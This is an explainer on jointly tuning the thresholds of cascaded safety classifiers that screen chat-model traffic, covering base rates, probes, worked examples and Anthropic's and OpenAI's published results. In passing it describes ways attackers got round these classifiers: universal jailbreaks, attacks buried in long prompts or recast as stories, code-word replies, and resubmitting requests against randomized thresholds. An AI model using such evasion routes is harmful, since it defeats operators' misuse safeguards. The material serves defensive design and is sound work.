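# Setting the thresholds of a multi-stage safety classifier jointly

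## What is a cascade of safety classifiers, and what do its thresholds decide?

A safety classifier is a program that reads a message to an AI model, or the model's reply, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chat models use them to stop requests for help with, say, making a chemical weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. The most accurate classifiers tend to be large language models themselves, and running one on every message is expensive. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), it could double the cost of the service if the classifier is about as capable as the model it monitors.

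The usual way to avoid this expense is a cascade, a sequence of classifiers, or stages. The first stage takes little compute and screens all the traffic, while later stages take more compute and receive only what the earlier ones pass on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade in commercial use that guards the company's Claude models.

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chat model why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. The first stage of the classifier gives the message a score of 0.31. Its threshold, the score at which its action changes, is 0.20, so it escalates the message, which means sending it to the next stage instead of deciding now. The second stage, a larger model with a threshold of 0.70, gives the message 0.08, and the teacher gets an answer, perhaps after a short delay. Someone else asks how to make a nerve agent, framing the request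 as a short story. That message scores 0.55 at the first stage and 0.93 at the second, and the system refuses it. A request for a pancake recipe scores 0.02 at the first stage, so the second stage never runs, as is the case for nearly all traffic.

A threshold only requires scores that rank harmful messages mostly near the top, so a score of 0.31 need not mean a 31% chance of harm. The operator chooses where in that ranking to set the threshold, and a cascade has at least two thresholds to set.

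### Recall, false positives and escalation

The table follows a million messages through a two-stage system. The counts are invented, for ease of arithmetic.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Flagged by the second stage and refused | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the cascade flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Five of the ten misses happened at the first stage and five at the second. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the cascade flags, here 1,000 out of 999,900, or about 0.1%. The escalation rate is the share of all traffic that a stage sends to the next stage, here 5%. Each stage also has its own recall and false positive rate, which can differ greatly from the cascade's. The first stage in the table,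 for example, has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Recall and false positive rate refer to the whole cascade unless a stage is named.

OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) reports end-to-end recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, using a two-stage cascade that scans all conversations. Recall depends on which harmful messages are in the test, and OpenAI measured both figures on a deliberately difficult set of examples, so neither is the share of harmful traffic that the system stops on an ordinary day.

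### What a low base rate does

One message in 10,000 in the table is harmful. That share is the base rate, and it makes a false positive rate of 0.1% much worse than it sounds. A thousandth of the harmless traffic is about 1,000 false flags, against 100 harmful messages in total. That is ten false flags for every harmful message, caught or not. Only 90 of the 1,090 refusals are correct, about 8%. This last share is the precision, and Bayes' theorem gives it for any base rate *π*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

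precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises precision from 8% to 47%.

Intrusion detection systems had this problem long before chat models did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are still false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the main limit on such a detector, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

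A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some of the content chat companies look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. Those messages call for care more than refusal, but the calculations for detecting them are the same. The results are uncertain because, as OpenAI warned, small differences in how one measures such rare events can change the estimates a good deal.

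### Why the first stage can be lenient

With harmless messages outnumbering harmful ones 10,000 to one, it matters what happens to a harmless message that looks suspicious. If it is refused, the user gets no answer. If it is escalated, the operator uses some extra computing and the user perhaps waits a little longer, but the second stage usually clears the message. In the table, the first stage wrongly flags 49,995 harmless messages, and 98% of them still get an ordinary reply. If the first stage refused messages on its own, with the same threshold, all 49,995 would be refused. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager instead of declining it.

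So an operator can set the first threshold low, and has a strong reason to, because a harmful message that the first stage clears never reaches a later stage. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of systems that screen web requests for attacks, put various classifiers that take little compute in front of a more accurate model, Jev. Each classifier forwarded the fifth of traffic it ranked most suspicious. Jev alone caught 99% of one family of attacks that had been absent from training. The cascade caught 19% when its first stage worked from short sequences of text, because most of the attacks Jev could have recognised never reached it. With ModernBERT, a small language model, as the first stage, the cascade caught 79%.

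A more lenient first-stage threshold uses more compute because it escalates more messages. Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per message and the second uses 100. Escalating 5% of messages then takes an average of 6 units per message, and escalating 20% takes 21, compared with 100 for running the second stage on everything. Escalated content also takes longer to process. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a child-safety image filter whose first stage takes 11.7 milliseconds per image and whose full pipeline takes 120. Some images in that filter go to the second stage regardless of their score because they contain text.

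### What fills the stages

Word rules check whether a message matches any pattern on a list, which takes about as little computation as a stage can. The next step up is a statistical classifier, which works from counts of words and character sequences and runs on an ordinary processor. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) chains word rules, a statistical classifier and a small neural network. The statistical stage settled 80% of prompts when the attacks resembled its training examples. A cascade works only if the early stage gives low-confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong, so that they move on to the next stage. On unfamiliar collections of attacks, however, the same kind of classifier scored 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the neural network.

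A probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside the guarded model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, on the way to producing text. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

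Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ the squeezing function. The model already computes *x*, so the sum is the only extra work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

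A probe needs the guarded model's activations, which only someone who runs the model can read, and it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. When Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its output over the whole prompt, it missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Probes with a better way of combining the tokens missed under 5%.

Small fine-tuned models are language models with extra training on labelled examples of harmful and harmless content. They use far more compute than a probe but much less than the large prompted models that often come last in a cascade. A prompted model receives written instructions along with the content and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one such model, which reads a policy supplied by the developer and reasons about whether the content breaks it. Running it on everything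 would be too slow and take too much compute, so for subjects such as biology OpenAI first selects content with "small, fast, and high-recall classifiers". Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

Two things complicate setting the thresholds. The first stage may detect a topic rather than harm. The one in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system, for example, looks for content *related* to biology or cybersecurity, most of which is presumably harmless. And a prompted model used as the second stage may return only a yes or no, as Gemini does in the experiments by Kramár and colleagues, so there is no second score to set a threshold on. Human reviewers, who are slower and more expensive than any model, may follow the automated stages. OpenAI, for instance, sends some high-risk accounts to manual review.

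### Three ways to combine the scores

In a two-stage **AND cascade**, the system flags a message only if the first stage's score *s*₁ exceeds its threshold *t*₁ and the second stage's score *s*₂ exceeds its threshold *t*₂. The bleach question went through a system of this design. Adding a stage can remove flags but never create them, so false positives fall, and recall falls too or at best stays the same. The cascade's recall can never exceed that of the stage with the lowest recall.

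A **two-threshold stage** can also flag a message by itself. It clears scores below a lower threshold, flags scores above an upper one and escalates those in between. Kramár and colleagues put a probe of this type in front of a prompted Gemini model. When about 8% of prompts went on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single probe. It starts with the linear part, which takes little compute, and adds more complex terms only while the score is between *τ* and 1 − *τ*, the range too uncertain for a decision.

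The upper threshold saves money on blatant cases, but it removes the second check that made it safe for the first stage to be lenient. If a harmless message scores above this threshold, the weakest classifier in the system refuses it without further review. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold therefore has to be very high. If it is so high that no message can reach it, the design becomes an AND cascade again.

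The third design uses a **merged score**. In both designs above, the first score has done its work once a message is escalated, and the last stage decides alone. A merged score keeps the earlier evidence. The final version of the system in Cunningham and colleagues computes, for each escalated exchange,

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

where each *z* is a logit, the raw score before squeezing, with 0 as the halfway point. Take a final threshold of 0 for illustration. A message with a probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −1 gets 1.2 and a refusal, although the classifier alone would have cleared it. With −2 from the probe and 1 from the classifier the result is −0.65, and the message goes through, although the classifier alone would have flagged it. Merging helps when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the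 probe and an external classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) than scores from two external classifiers did.

### Stage-wise and joint tuning

In all three designs, the thresholds depend on each other. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% can reach it with a strict first stage and a lenient second, or the other way round. Both settings refuse the same number of harmless users, but they can differ widely in recall and in how much they cost to run.

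Stage-wise tuning does not account for this and gives each threshold a target for its own stage. Cunningham and colleagues tuned an earlier, two-classifier version of their system this way. They set the first threshold so that the first classifier would flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and the second so that the second classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both targets are sensible and easy to check. But because this was an AND cascade, its flag rate on WildChat could not exceed 0.1% and would normally be lower. The operator could have used the remaining allowance of false positives to lower the second threshold, which might have increased recall.

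*Escalate or Close* partly closes that gap. It fixes the first stage's share at 20% of traffic, then sets Jev's threshold so that the cascade *as a whole* flags 5% of the harmless traffic in a calibration set, a set of labelled examples not used in training. Only the second threshold therefore depends on the end result.

Joint tuning varies all the thresholds together and evaluates each combination by the whole cascade's recall, false positives, cost and delay. Kramár and colleagues did this for the two thresholds on their probe. They tried pairs of values on validation data and recorded the cascade's cost and error rate for each pair, weighting some errors more heavily than others. The pairs for which no other pair has both a lower cost and a lower error rate make up the cost-error frontier, and the operator picks a point on it to suit the budget.

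## How is the joint problem written down, and what does a worked example show?

An operator usually starts from limits. The service may refuse at most one harmless message in a thousand, for instance, and screening may use only so much compute. Within those limits, the operator wants to catch as many harmful messages as possible. For a two-stage AND cascade with thresholds *t*₁ and *t*₂, that gives the following problem:

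maximize *R*(*t*₁, *t*₂), subject to *F*(*t*₁, *t*₂) ≤ *α* and *C*(*t*₁) ≤ *B*

Here *R* is the cascade's recall, *F* its false positive rate and *C* the expected cost of screening one message, while *α* and *B* are the limits. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per message, the second costs *c*₂, and the escalation rate is *g*, then

*C* = *c*₁ + *g* · *c*₂

The second threshold doesn't affect how much compute the classifier uses, because the second stage has to run before its score can be compared with that threshold.

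The escalation rate is *g* = *πr*₁ + (1 − *π*)*a*₁, where *π* is the base rate of harmful messages and *r*₁ and *a*₁ are the first stage's own recall and false positive rate. When one message in 10,000 is harmful, the harmful term *πr*₁ is at most 0.01% of traffic, so *g* is practically equal to *a*₁, and nearly all of the second stage's compute goes to rechecking harmless messages. *Automatic Cascade Training with Perturbation Bias* (Sun, Rehg and Bobick, 2004) makes the same approximation for face detection, where hardly any of the scanned image regions contain a face.

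The formula also assumes that escalated messages cost about as much to check as any others. If long conversations escalate more often than short ones, *c*₁ + *g* · *c*₂ underestimates the cost when *c*₂ is an average over all messages. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by calculating each document's cost from its length and adding up the results.

Both thresholds appear in *R* and *F*, so an operator has to compare pairs of thresholds. *Classifier Performance*, a Hewlett-Packard patent (Luo, 2008), defines a list of thresholds for any number of stages as optimal if no other list gives a higher detection rate with an equal or lower false positive rate. Luo notes that adjusting each stage separately to reduce its own misses gives no guarantee for the whole sequence. *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers* (Luo, 2005) applied two joint methods to a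 well-known face detector, and one greatly improved it.

Using two thresholds in the first stage adds a third variable but doesn't otherwise change the problem. If a share *b*₁ of harmless messages scores above the upper threshold, and the two stages' errors are independent, the false positive rate becomes *b*₁ + (*a*₁ − *b*₁)*a*₂, where *a*₂ is the second stage's own false positive rate. The escalation rate falls to about *a*₁ − *b*₁.

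### Other forms of the problem

An operator who already knows how much harm the system must catch can instead fix that requirement and minimize computation. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) does this for image detectors. It takes a detector that must miss nothing and looks for the division into stages that needs the least computation. The best size for an early stage depends on the stages after it, so choosing the sizes one at a time, in order, does not minimize total computation.

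He and colleagues minimize the cost of a system that finds documents matching a description such as "mentions a billing problem". A small model first reads an excerpt. If its confidence misses a first threshold, it reads the full document, and if its confidence then misses a second threshold, the document goes to a large model. The operator limits the share of documents on which the cascade may disagree with the large model. Loosening the first threshold settles more documents from the excerpt alone but uses up some of the permitted disagreements, so the second threshold may have to become stricter and send more documents to the large model. Whether this saves money depends on which documents are settled at a different stage and how long they are.

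That kind of error limit would be a poor choice for a safety cascade, because it counts misses and false flags together. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that clears every message is wrong about only 0.01% of them, so it would pass almost any limit on total error despite having zero recall. A safety cascade needs either separate limits on misses and false flags or a heavy weight on misses.

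Another form limits the escalation rate directly. Goulding (1993), in *Resource Constrained Detection*, a thesis on radar, maximizes detection subject to a limit on how many cases a stage passes on. In one example, a ship's gun can fire once a second, so the radar should pass it the most suspicious echoes at that rate, whatever the false alarm rate turns out to be. This form is practical because an operator can count escalations as they happen, while counting false positives requires someone to find out which flagged cases were harmless. When harmful messages are rare and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constant, limiting escalation is the same as limiting cost.

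The last form replaces the cost limit with a weight on cost, *λ*. The operator chooses *λ* and minimizes error + *λ* × cost, so a higher *λ* produces a less accurate cascade with a lower cost. In 2010, Saberian and Vasconcelos used a sum of this type to design whole detectors, including the number of stages. The same *λ* applies to the entire cascade. *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017) criticizes earlier work that gave each stage its own abstract penalty for passing a case on. It instead derives the penalties by multiplying the actual costs by *λ*, which ties them to each other.

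Minimizing a weighted sum of cost and error usually leads to the same thresholds as minimizing error within a fixed budget. The two can differ because, with a finite set of examples, the possible threshold pairs form separate points on a plot of cost against error. Kramár and colleagues show that some single pair always minimizes the weighted sum. A fixed budget, however, can fall between two points, and the best way to spend exactly that budget may then be to pick one of the two pairs at random for each message. Kramár and colleagues advise caution about this, since an attacker can resubmit the same request until the more lenient pair comes up.

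### A cascade worked in full

Suppose that scores for harmless messages are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 at both stages. Scores for harmful messages are distributed the same way, except that the mean is 2 at the first stage and 3 at the second. A random harmful message then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time at the first stage and 98% at the second. Among harmless messages the two scores are independent, and the same is true among harmful ones. The first stage uses 1 unit of compute per message and the second uses 20. The cascade may flag at most 0.1% of harmless messages.

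An operator who tunes stage by stage might ask the first stage to catch 95% of harmful messages, and the second to flag 0.1% of harmless messages when used alone. The first target gives *t*₁ = 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and 36.1% of harmless messages score above that. The second gives *t*₂ = 3.090, which 46.4% of harmful messages exceed. Because the scores are independent, the rates of the two stages multiply:

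*R* = 0.95 × 0.464 = 0.441

*F* = 0.361 × 0.001 = 0.00036

*C* = 1 + 0.361 × 20 = 8.2

The cascade misses more than half of the harmful messages while producing only 36% of the false positives it is allowed. The table compares these results with those from other settings.

| Setting | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise tuning | 0.36 | 3.09 | 44.1% | 0.036% | 36.1% | 8.2 |
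| Same, with stage 2 reset | 0.36 | 2.77 | 56.0% | 0.1% | 36.1% | 8.2 |
| Joint tuning, no budget | 0.96 | 2.52 | 58.3% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 4.4 |
| Joint tuning, budget of 3 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 57.3% | 0.1% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Joint tuning, budget of 2 | 1.64 | 2.05 | 52.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Stage 2 alone, on everything | none | 3.09 | 46.4% | 0.1% | none | 20 |

Most of the gain in recall comes from the simplest correction, which is to keep the first threshold and lower the second until the whole cascade flags 0.1% of harmless messages. The second stage receives only 36.1% of harmless messages, so it can flag 0.001 / 0.361 = 0.28% of those it receives. This raises recall by 12 percentage points without using more compute.

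Joint tuning adds only another 2 points of recall, but it nearly halves the cost. It does so by making the first stage stricter, which seems to contradict the case for a lenient one. The first stage now misses 15% of harmful messages instead of 5%, but it escalates less than half as many harmless ones. The second stage can therefore flag 0.59% of the messages it receives, which raises its recall from 59% to 69%. That gain outweighs the first stage's extra misses, so overall recall rises from 0.95 × 0.589 = 0.560 to 0.851 × 0.685 = 0.583.

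Above a compute level of 4.4, escalating more messages lowers recall because it forces the second threshold up. An operator with a compute budget of 8.2 should therefore leave nearly half of it unused. For budgets below 4.4, the two limits determine both thresholds, so no search is needed. With a budget of 3, for example, the operator can escalate (3 − 1) / 20 = 10% of traffic, so the second stage may flag 0.1% / 10% = 1% of the harmless messages that reach it.

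At a cost of 2 per message, the jointly tuned cascade has higher recall than the stage-wise cascade has at 8.2. The lowest-cost thresholds that match the stage-wise recall of 44% and meet the 0.1% limit would escalate 2% of traffic and cost about 1.4 per message, roughly a sixth of the stage-wise cost.

The last row of the table shows that the cascade also outperforms the second stage alone. Running the second stage on every message costs 20 and catches 46.4%. The cascade does better because two independent tests provide more evidence about a message than one. Real classifiers seldom make independent errors, since a large model will often flag the same harmless messages as a small one. A later section examines how much the results depend on the assumption of independence.

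The example is small enough to search completely, but its set of acceptable threshold pairs is not convex, meaning that a point halfway between two acceptable pairs can be unacceptable. He and colleagues prove that the corresponding set for their cascade is also, in general, not convex. In the example, the cascade flags just under 0.1% of harmless messages with thresholds of 3.1 and −3.1, and the same share with −3.1 and 3.1. Halfway between these two acceptable pairs, at thresholds of 0 and 0, it flags 25%, which is unacceptable.

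### The condition for the best split

Why does the best setting escalate 17% of messages and not 10% or 36%? The answer depends on how quickly each stage's recall changes with its false positive rate, in relative terms. Economists call such a quantity an elasticity:

*e* = (d*r* / d*a*) · (*a* / *r*)

An elasticity of 0.2 means that a 1% relative increase in a stage's false positive rate raises its recall by 0.2%, also in relative terms. In the second row of the table, the first stage has an elasticity of 0.105 and the second has 0.215. If the operator makes the first stage slightly stricter, so that *a*₁ falls by 1%, that stage's recall drops by 0.105%. The cascade's false positive rate is *a*₁*a*₂, so *a*₂ can rise by 1% without raising it, which increases the second stage's recall by 0.215%. The cascade then catches about 0.11% more and escalates fewer messages. The operator should keep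 making this trade until it no longer helps.

Cost enters the same way. Let *λ* be the relative gain in recall that the operator demands for one extra unit of cost per message. Now consider the reverse trade, in which *a*₁ rises by a small proportion *δ* and *a*₂ falls by the same proportion. The false positive rate stays where it was. Recall is the product *r*₁*r*₂, so it changes by a proportion (*e*₁ − *e*₂)*δ*. The escalation rate rises by *a*₁*δ*, which adds *c*₂*a*₁*δ* to the cost. At the best setting a small trade in either direction gains nothing, so the two effects must balance:

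*e*₁ − *e*₂ = *λ* · *c*₂ · *a*₁

The left side is the recall the cascade gains when the operator moves some leniency from the second stage to the first. The right side is the weight the operator gives to the additional escalations. If compute is free, *λ* is 0 and the two elasticities must be equal. If compute has a price, the operator should stop loosening the first stage before the elasticities are equal, while the first stage's is still higher.

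For normal scores with variance 1, the elasticity of a stage is *h*(*t* − *m*) / *h*(*t*), where *m* is the mean score of harmful messages and *h*(*x*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *x* divided by the area to its right. At the jointly tuned thresholds this gives

*e*₁ = 0.272 / 1.491 = 0.183

*e*₂ = 0.518 / 2.838 = 0.183

So the condition holds with *λ* = 0, as it should. With a budget of 3, the elasticities are 0.230 and 0.159. Their difference is 0.071 and *c*₂*a*₁ is 2, so *λ* is 0.035. At that point, increasing the budget by one unit per message would raise recall at a rate of 3.5%, or about 2 percentage points, and the operator can judge whether that gain justifies the extra compute. With a budget of 2, the rate is almost 16%. In the second row of the table, however, *e*₁ − *e*₂ is −0.11. A setting where the difference is negative cannot be justified at any price of compute,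 even a very low one.

Goulding derived the version without costs for radar, using much the same argument about small trades. When both rates are plotted on logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope of the curve, so an engineer can read it off the graph. The thesis also covers a case in which the condition fails. In a standard model of targets whose echoes fluctuate in strength, each stage's elasticity is constant and the stage with the weaker signal always has the higher one, so the two can never be equal. If compute is free, the best choice is to set the weaker stage's threshold so low that everything passes, which amounts to removing the stage. If compute costs money, the condition does have a solution, *a*₁ = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*λc*₂), provided that this is less than 1. Such a first stage adds nothing to accuracy and is worth having only because it saves money.

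The condition also explains why an operator should not tune every stage with the same trade-off between misses and false positives. At the jointly tuned thresholds of the example, allowing one more percentage point of false positives at a stage raises that stage's recall by about 0.9 points for the first stage and about 21 for the second. The elasticities are equal, but the ordinary slopes differ by a factor of 23 because the second stage has a far lower false positive rate.

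Sun and colleagues faced this problem in face detectors with many stages. They rated each stage by log(*r*) / log(*a*), where *r* is its recall and *a* its false positive rate. This ratio stays the same when several identical stages with independent errors are chained together. In one comparison, a fixed trade-off of 12 to 1 gave a first stage with a recall of 98.85% and a false positive rate of 53.85%, while their measure gave 99.5% and 69.55%. The second setting rejects fewer non-faces per stage but would find more faces overall if every stage had the same rates. To reach a false positive rate of one in a million, the first setting would need about 22 stages and find 77% of faces, while the second would need about 38 and find 83%. At the ninth stage, where the task was harder, both methods gave the same recall and false positive rate.

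### What error weights do

A limit on false positives implies a judgment about how bad a miss is. In the worked example, ignoring compute use, raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.11% increases recall by about one percentage point. Among a million messages, 100 of them harmful, that means refusing 100 more harmless messages to catch about one more harmful one. More precisely, the rate at 0.1% is 94 extra refusals per extra catch. An operator who is content with the 0.1% limit is therefore treating a missed harmful message as roughly as bad as 94 wrongful refusals.

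The operator can also make this judgment explicit by minimizing a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate. According to *Optimal operating point on FROC*, a guide for software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, Metz solved the problem for a single classifier in 1978. The best threshold depends on how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is, though seriousness is difficult to quantify in practice.

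Kramár and colleagues used weights of this sort for their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 5 to missed attacks, 2 to false flags on "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) and 50 to false flags on ordinary traffic. These weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of messages. If 1 message in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack therefore counts about as much as 1,000 false flags on ordinary traffic, even though the weight on those false flags is ten times higher.

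Earlier in the project they had used 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, which lowers that figure to about 200. They raised it to 5 because the false negative rates were extremely high. The table shows the effect on the probe design they selected for further tests.

| Test set | Weights 5:2:50 | Weights 1:2:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
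| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks placed in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With the lower weight on misses, false flags fell by about 70% on both kinds of short harmless prompt, while the probe missed about twice as many short attacks and three times as many in long prompts. The threshold may not explain all of this, because Kramár and colleagues used the same weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs, so the two columns may come from different runs. But lowering the relative weight on misses has a similar effect in the worked example. If a false positive rate counts ten times as much as a miss rate, the best thresholds flag 0.9% of harmless messages and miss 19% of harmful ones. If it counts fifty times as much, they flag 0.2% and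 miss 34%.

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the results confusing because they jump suddenly at the limit. A classifier slightly over the limit fails outright, even if it catches far more attacks than one slightly under it. A weighted average avoids these jumps but can hide a serious failure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash returns only a yes or no, so the weights did not affect its decisions. Its rank still differed, from first of 16 classifiers with the weights 5:2:50 to eighth of 15 with 1:2:50. One of the probes that overtook it missed 92% of the attacks in very long prompts. That probe ranked third because it flagged only 0.08% of ordinary short prompts and none of the ordinary long ones, and ordinary traffic had a weight of 50.

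## How do deployed safety systems set their thresholds?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the threshold values of its classifiers, but both have explained how they chose some of them. Anthropic's account is more detailed, covering several versions of one system and giving the compute, refusal rate and attack results for each.

The first version, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), ran two classifiers on all traffic, so it was not a cascade. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic generated training examples for them from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic had 183 outsiders attack a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. To win, they had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

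According to Anthropic, the classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, though participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The classifiers also increased compute by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. Both figures were high for a service with so little harmful traffic, and the later versions were mostly attempts to lower them.

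### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- The *last generation* is a reimplementation of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies.
- The *exchange classifier* is a single model that reads each reply together with its prompt. Some attackers had persuaded Claude to write in code words, which look harmless to a classifier that sees only the reply.
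- The *two-stage cascade* puts a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small one costs about a third as much to run.
- The *production system* replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
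|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic paid testers up to $35,000 for such attacks. Four of the attacks on the previous generation worked on all eight questions, as did one attack on the exchange classifier. No attack from the bounty programme worked on all eight against either cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

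The drop in compute is large and easy to verify, but the differences in robustness are much less certain because they depend on so few successful attacks. If successes occur independently and at a constant rate, a production system as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade would have one success or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At the last generation's rate, the chance would be 12%. The conditions also changed between campaigns. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised some rewards and gave testers practice questions, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The table therefore supports the claim that the cascades were not clearly easier to break than the designs that ran a full classifier on everything, but it can't establish that the production system is the most robust of the four.

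Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' reimplementation of the last generation, which refused 0.073%. The production system also refuses about 140 more messages per million than the two-stage cascade. All these rates are shares of total traffic, so they include some correct refusals.

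### From separate targets to a target for the whole system

One target is enough to set the threshold of a system with one classifier. For the exchange classifier, the target was a refusal rate of 0.1% on the WildChat conversations. Cunningham and colleagues used the same target for the last generation, which had two classifiers that could each block a request. The target alone doesn't determine how to divide the 0.1% between the two classifiers.

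The two-stage cascade is the earlier example of tuning each stage separately. The first stage had a recall target on red-team attacks, and the second stage, used alone, had the same 0.1% target. Neither target accounts for compute. The first stage ended up escalating about 10% of traffic because of its recall target and the quality of the small classifier.

Such targets can waste part of the permitted false positives, but the published refusal rates suggest that they wasted very little here. The exchange classifier, which had the same 0.1% target but no first stage, refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the cascade refused 0.036%. If the two stages' errors had been independent, a first stage that escalates 10% of harmless messages would have removed about 90% of the second stage's false positives, leaving a refusal rate nearer 0.004%. The small first-stage classifier apparently escalated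 almost every message that the large second-stage one would have flagged.

This comparison is rough because the exchange classifier came from an older model than the cascade's second stage, and Anthropic measured the two refusal rates in different weeks. Still, those differences are very unlikely to hide a ninefold reduction. Resetting the second threshold gained 12 percentage points of recall in the worked example, where errors are independent, but Anthropic would probably have gained far less.

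The larger unused allowance for refusals came from the choice of test data. The exchange classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat but less than 0.05% of real traffic. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of its users' messages, it could have lowered the threshold considerably.

Cunningham and colleagues report an escalation rate of 5.5% for the production system, whose merged score is weighted 0.55 to 0.45, but they do not explain how they chose the probe's threshold or the final one. Their preliminary experiments came closer to joint tuning. They varied the probe's threshold, which changes how much traffic reaches the second stage, and calibrated each system in the comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Because the limit on refusals applies to the final decision, the probe's threshold can be adjusted to trade compute against robustness.

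On a stored collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, one of these combinations let fewer attacks through than the larger classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The larger classifier accounts for nearly all of the compute, so that combination must have escalated roughly 1% of traffic. Anthropic escalates more than five times that share in production. It may have wanted a margin against attackers who target the probe, or the probe may give real traffic higher scores than it gave the test data.

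In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the merged score less strictly, picking the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the same exchanges they used to report the results. This makes the results look better than they would on new attacks, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

Long replies complicate both thresholds. The probe scores a reply continuously as Claude writes it and escalates the exchange if the score crosses the threshold even once, so a long reply has more chances to trigger an escalation than a short one. The probe uses a moving average of its recent scores to keep one odd word from triggering an escalation, but an operator who measured false positives only on short conversations would still underestimate them for long ones.

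### What the thresholds can save

The cost formula from the previous section, *C* = *c*₁ + *g* · *c*₂, reproduces most of Anthropic's compute figures. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small classifier uses about 0.33 and the probe almost none. Both cascades use a second stage fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, so *c*₂ should be about the same in each. Two rows below describe real systems, and the others are hypothetical.

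| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total | First stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier on everything (hypothetical) | none | 1 | 1 | none |
| Small classifier, 10% escalated (two-stage cascade) | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.433 | 77% |
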